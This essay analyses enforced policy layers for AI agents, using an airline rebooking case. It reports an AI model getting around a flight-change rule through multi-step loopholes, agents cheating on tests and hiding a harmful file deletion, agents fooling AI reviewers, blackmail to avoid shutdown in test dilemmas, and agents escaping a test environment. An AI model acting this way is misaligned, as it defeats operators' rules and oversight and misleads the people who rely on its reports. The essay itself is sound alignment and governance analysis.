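Rules can stop working when somebody changes a tool. Suppose the airline renames update_reservation_flights, so that rules for the old name no longer apply. Without its permission, the agent can't change any flights and customers will soon complain, but the loss of a prohibition may go unnoticed. Whether forbidden calls then go through depends on the other rules. Jinno's test used a general permission for everything that no rule forbids. This is convenient but gives up the protection of default-deny, and the agent could also use any new tool immediately.

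By default, AWS rejects a new rule that doesn't fit the current tool schema. Developers can choose to ignore validation findings, for instance while the schema is changing, and Jinno's commands did so. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks for malformed policies before a change leaves the developer's computer.

A schema check cannot detect that a rule is out of date. If the airline starts to allow basic economy changes within 24 hours of booking, the old rule is still valid code and continues to block them. Google's plain-language rules are easier to edit, but the judge must interpret the new wording correctly.

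Amazon's tools can show how an edit changes what a policy allows. In one AWS example, a discount excludes limited-edition products, and an edit narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order of 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analyser reports that the new rules are more permissive.

Few published figures exist for the labour involved. Chethan's four to eight hours per industry and LedgerAgent's 28 predicates come from research prototypes and cover the initial work but not maintenance. The total labour probably depends most on how often the company changes its tools and policies, and on whether one person is responsible for updating the rules.

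### What an auditor needs

A transcript shows what the customer and the agent wrote and which tools the agent called. An auditor who wants to know whether a flight change was allowed has to find the policy that applied on that day, work out which clause was relevant and look up the booking as it was then. A good rule log records all of this at the moment of the decision:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:02:11Z",
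  "call": "update_reservation_flights",
  "booking": "QX7P2M",
  "rule": "basic_economy_no_flight_change",
  "rule_version": 7,
  "facts": {"cabin": "basic_economy", "flights_differ": true},
  "verdict": "deny"
}
```

If a rule is deterministic, an auditor can run the same version of the rule on the recorded facts and should get the same verdict. The log also includes calls that the engine allowed, so it can show that a check took place and not only that nothing went wrong. Finding every exception to one rule is much faster in the log than in transcripts.

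Kanno (2025) tested the preview version of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy with a refund limit of $1,000 and enforcement switched off (*Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*). In the ordinary logs, a $2,000 refund looked just as successful as a $500 one. The policy verdict appeared only in a separate trace, which gave the reason but not the amount, so an auditor would have to combine the two records. Viewing the traces still requires a one-time set-up, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*.

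Kanno's trace also listed no rule. The engine recorded a denial because no rule permitted the call, but the refund went through because enforcement was off. An auditor needs the complete set of rules in force at the time to explain such a verdict. Even a rule's name may not be enough, because a rule can change while its ID stays the same, as when a developer in AWS's guide to trial runs lowers a threshold from 0.7 to 0.65. The company should therefore keep a dated copy of every version of its rules.

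Google's sample entry contains the tool, the verdict and the judge's reason, but no rule or version. The reason is generated text that may help staff improve a rule, but an auditor who reruns the judge could get a different verdict.

### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and both the provider and the company using the system must keep those logs for at least six months. The systems must also be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing a person's credit, but an airline's rebooking agent would not normally be high-risk.

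The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. A company should check the current text of the Act before relying on either date. The Act does not require a policy engine or a log that records rule versions, though such a log would make it easier to reconstruct what happened.

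Since May 25, 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand that a human review it. A company that moves a rule from a prompt into a policy engine must still provide this review, because a refusal by deterministic code is also an automated decision.

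ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for managing AI systems, includes a control on event logs. The standard is voluntary, but a large customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

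## Is an agent that obeys its specification aligned?

A complete rule log can show that every change an agent made complied with the airline's rules. But an aligned agent does what its operator and users legitimately want, and the rules contain only the part of this that somebody wrote down.

There is still a good case for treating enforcement as a way of aligning agents. The strongest claim for it is that enforced rules work whatever the model's motives are. People can also read and change the rules. The weakest claim is that somebody is responsible for each rule.

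### Rules that work whatever the model's motives

The basic economy gate blocks a forbidden flight change whether the model misread the ticket, obeyed an attacker's planted instruction or responded to a sad story. This is useful because motives are hard to check. One way to check them is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This change doesn't affect the gate, which doesn't use the model's reasoning.

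An agent's motives would be less of a worry if training reliably produced good behaviour. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

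The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five runs of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

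These figures support both sides. Even the best model cheats sometimes, so a gate could still catch some cheating. But the best and worst models differ so much that an operator may prevent more cheating by choosing a well-trained model than by adding rules. A gate could have blocked the deletion of the file only if somebody had thought to write a rule about files in use.

Enforcement is also independent of the agent's motives only when the rules are deterministic. If an LLM judge makes the decision, a misbehaving agent may be able to persuade it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the agents had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was explicitly told to look for that kind of cheating.

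### Readable rules and responsibility for them

An employee can read the airline's compiled rules in a few minutes, and an engineer can usually replace a rule much faster than a developer can retrain a model. Nobody can read a model's values from its weights this way, and asking the model is not a good substitute. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The models still answered differently when asked what they think than when asked what Claude thinks, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

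If each rule has a version number and an author, a company can find out who approved the rule behind a mistaken refusal. But the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answer without any such record, so a specification layer probably helps a company trace a mistake more than it helps a customer get compensation. Even if every rule has an owner, nobody may have decided what the rules should permit together.

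### How Claude Opus 4.5 changed an unchangeable ticket

That happened when Claude Opus 4.5 took the airline tests in τ²-bench and changed a basic economy customer's flights by upgrading the ticket first. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the plan could also include a downgrade afterwards. A precise gate would allow every call:

| Proposed change | Cabin on record | Do the flights differ? | Verdict |
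|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to economy, keep the flights | Basic economy | No | Allowed |
| Move the flights to Friday, keep the cabin | Economy | Yes | Allowed |
| Downgrade to basic economy, keep the flights | Economy | No | Allowed |

The customer ends up with a basic economy ticket for Friday. If the agent had tried to do this in a single call, the gate would have blocked it, but the rule allows the same result through several calls.

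The model also found a second route by cancelling the booking and making a new one with the dates the customer wanted. It reasoned that this did not count as a "modification". Anyone may buy a new ticket, but the airline's cancellation rule limits this route to customers who have grounds to cancel, such as insurance that covers their reason.

Nobody instructed the model to look for these routes, and Anthropic says empathy appeared to drive the behaviour. When a simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic describes the model as helpful but says it follows the letter of its instructions over their spirit. It advises companies to write precise policies, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one method of reaching it.

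Software could find some of these routes before deployment. For this rule, a booking has only six relevant states, since it can be in any of three cabins with either the old or the new flights. A short program could try every permitted sequence of changes and report that a basic economy booking can end up with new flights. Someone at the airline would then have to decide whether that is a loophole or a service the airline is willing to sell.

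### A rule about the past or a statement of purpose

If the airline decides that it is a loophole, it could make the rule depend on the history of the booking. In the Datalog notation used by the policy engine FORGE, only one condition changes:

```
Deny(a) :-
    is_tool(a, "update_reservation_flights"),
    r = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),
    EverBasicEconomy(r),
    FlightsDiffer(a, r).
```

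The engine has to derive the fact EverBasicEconomy from the booking's full record. If it used only the current conversation, a customer could upgrade today and call back tomorrow to change the flights. The rule also needs a warning, because the engine allows the upgrade and blocks only the later flight change. Otherwise, a customer might pay for the upgrade and then find out that they still cannot change their flights.

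The alternative is to state the purpose in the prompt. Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loopholes when the policy explained that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, not just a direct one. That wording covers both loopholes the model used and perhaps others that nobody has found. The system card gives no figures for this test, which involved one model and one policy.

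Both remedies could turn away legitimate customers, though not always the same ones. The entries for the statement of purpose are guesses at how a model would interpret it:

| Customer | Rule about the booking's history | Statement of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded months ago for a better seat and now needs another date | Refuses the change | Probably allows it, but may refuse |
| Wants an upgrade and mentions that the date might change | Allows the upgrade | May refuse the upgrade |
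| Cancels for an insured reason and books again | Allows both | May refuse the new booking as a path to a modification |

The history rule at least treats customers with the same booking record alike. With a statement of purpose, the outcome depends on what customers reveal about their plans, so a customer who admits to wanting another date may be refused an upgrade that a more secretive customer gets. The airline could soften the history rule, for example by applying it only in the first week after an upgrade, but customers could then get around it by waiting.

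A statement of purpose is still an instruction in a prompt. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

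Claude Opus 4.5 followed the airline's rule as written and stopped using the loopholes once it had a clearer one, whereas the models in the cybersecurity test broke a rule that was already clear. Explaining a rule's purpose seems to work well when a model has misjudged what the operator wants, and less well when it understands the rule but can do better on the task by breaking it. An operator who isn't sure which problem they face could use both remedies.

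### Was the loophole misaligned?

Anthropic's descriptions leave this question open, since its launch announcement called the solution legitimate. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whom the model is supposed to be aligned to, and considers the behaviour aligned as long as nobody has told the model to follow the spirit of the rules. Mowshowitz reports having had human agents do the same "in these exact situations", and argues that an airline that objects should fix its rule.

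This argument is reasonable for basic economy tickets, where the customer pays the price difference and nobody gets hurt, but it is less convincing as a general principle. An agent that looks for permitted routes to a forbidden result would be dangerous if the rule protected other people's money or medical records, because the same skill would work there. The announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, concedes that getting around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

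Mowshowitz also asked several models about the case. Claude Opus 4.5 described it as difficult but leaned towards helping the customer, while Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 sided with the airline. If the airline leaves the question to the model, the ticket conditions it applies in practice may change when it switches model suppliers. That is a good reason to write down the answer, whichever side it favours.

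### Incomplete rules, and rules that serve the operator

Specifications are always incomplete, and the loophole is one example. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who joked about how many such loopholes American law must contain. In defense of specification layers, instructions in a prompt are just as incomplete, and an enforced rule at least secures what it covers. But a partial rule protects less if the agent searches for a way around it, as the shift from web searches to infrastructure probing suggests.

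Specifications also serve the operator, whose interests may conflict with the customer's. An airline could write a rule that blocks every refund a supervisor hasn't approved, even refunds the airline owes, and a gate would enforce it perfectly. The test of 18 models as customer service agents showed that a private instruction can lead some models to lie to customers about what they are owed. An enforced rule could wrongly deny customers' claims even if the model is honest.

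One reply is that a regulator or court can demand an enforced rule and its log, which is harder to do with a tendency hidden in a model's weights. Operators can also write rules that protect customers, such as one that allows refunds only to the original card. But customers usually can't read the rules or logs, and the airline chooses which rules to write. Customers therefore need protection from outside the specification, through law or a model that refuses to deceive them.

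Letting the model side with the customer also has risks. The findings on Claude Opus 4.5 that Mowshowitz quotes include attempts at whistleblowing and "morally-motivated sabotage" when the model faced what looked like severe wrongdoing by an organisation. These occurred only in very extreme tests and less often than with earlier models, but Anthropic still recommends caution about giving the model broad latitude. A company will not want an agent that sabotages it because of a misunderstanding, even if the agent means well.

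### Unforeseen cases and unguarded routes

Sometimes no rule fits the situation. The airline's policy, for example, doesn't cover a customer who must reschedule a basic economy flight because of a death in the family, although many human employees would look for an exception. With default-deny, the gate refuses the change, and the agent can pass the customer to a supervisor. This is safe for the airline but slow for the customer, and it works only if there are enough supervisors. With default-allow, the outcome depends on the model's judgement, which the specification was supposed to make unnecessary.

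A specification layer also depends on every action passing through the check. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Narrow tools reduce the risk that an airline's agent will bypass the check, but a coding or research agent needs broad ones. If such an agent finds an unguarded way around the check, its training may be the only thing that keeps the agent from using it.

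### Training models on the reasons for rules

The main rival view is that a model should understand why a rule exists, so that it behaves well where no rule applies. Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, give the best evidence for this view. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, and the researchers think the good behaviour it taught did not carry over to agents.

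Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on about 3 million tokens of quite different examples achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of the dilemmas that resembled the test. In the smaller set, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice. The assistant has no decision of its own to make and no tools to misuse. The most important step in producing the advice was having a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

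In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Teaching a model the right action for known cases has the same weakness as writing rules for those cases in a specification layer, since neither does much about cases nobody listed.

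Kutasov and colleagues tested only their own company's models, on a limited set of scenarios, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The general idea is supported by *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the models' intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents had discussed.

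OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. In tests based on realistic chats and agent tasks, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The training material and models differed from Anthropic's, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. But a company can't assume that every kind of training on principles will improve the agent it deploys.

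The basic economy case is also a problem for this view. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, the model that upgraded the ticket. That training may well have improved the model's ethical reasoning, but could not teach it why this airline restricts cheap tickets, and the policy didn't include the reason either. A model can act on the reason for a rule only if somebody tells it the reason or it guesses correctly.

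### Whether the two approaches compete

Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes between controlling an AI's motivations and controlling its options. Training on reasons belongs to the first and specification layers to the second. Carlsmith discusses motivations mainly for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. A gate is designed to make some of those situations impossible, so in principle the two approaches address different failures.

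In practice, each affects how well the other works. Suppose an agent tries to bring about a forbidden result in a share $a$ of its tasks, and the rules recognise a share $d$ of those attempts. After a refusal, the agent reaches the same result by an unguarded route with probability $s$. The share of tasks that end in a violation is then

$$a\,\big[(1-d) + d\,s\big]$$

With $a = 4\%$ and $d = 0.9$, violations occur in 0.4% of tasks if the agent always accepts a refusal. If it finds another route after 30% of refusals ($s = 0.3$), violations rise to about 1.5% of tasks. Whether a gate blocks a single call does not depend on the model's motives, but the total number of violations does. Better rules raise $d$, while better training can lower both $a$ and $s$.

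Other agents may also learn from a refused attempt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A deterministic gate would refuse every exact copy of a forbidden call, but an agent that imitates the aim could try a different method. Companies that run several agents might therefore want to keep refused calls out of the record that agents share, but still show them to staff.

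If the specification layer refuses calls more often after a model update, the new model may be less well aligned, even if no customer has noticed. The experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that training the model on exactly these calls until the refusals stop could remove this evidence without fixing the underlying tendency.

The approaches do conflict over how much discretion the agent should have. A strict specification leaves a well-trained model little room for judgement, and an airline that relies on the model's judgement has to accept less predictable decisions. Kutasov and colleagues generated their best examples of dilemmas using instructions that suggest a compromise. Under these instructions, the model should object openly to a rule it considers unjust and argue for changing it, but leave the final decision to humans. An agent that behaved this way would tell the grieving customer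 that it can't change the flights and ask a supervisor to make an exception, rather than upgrade the ticket to get around the rule.
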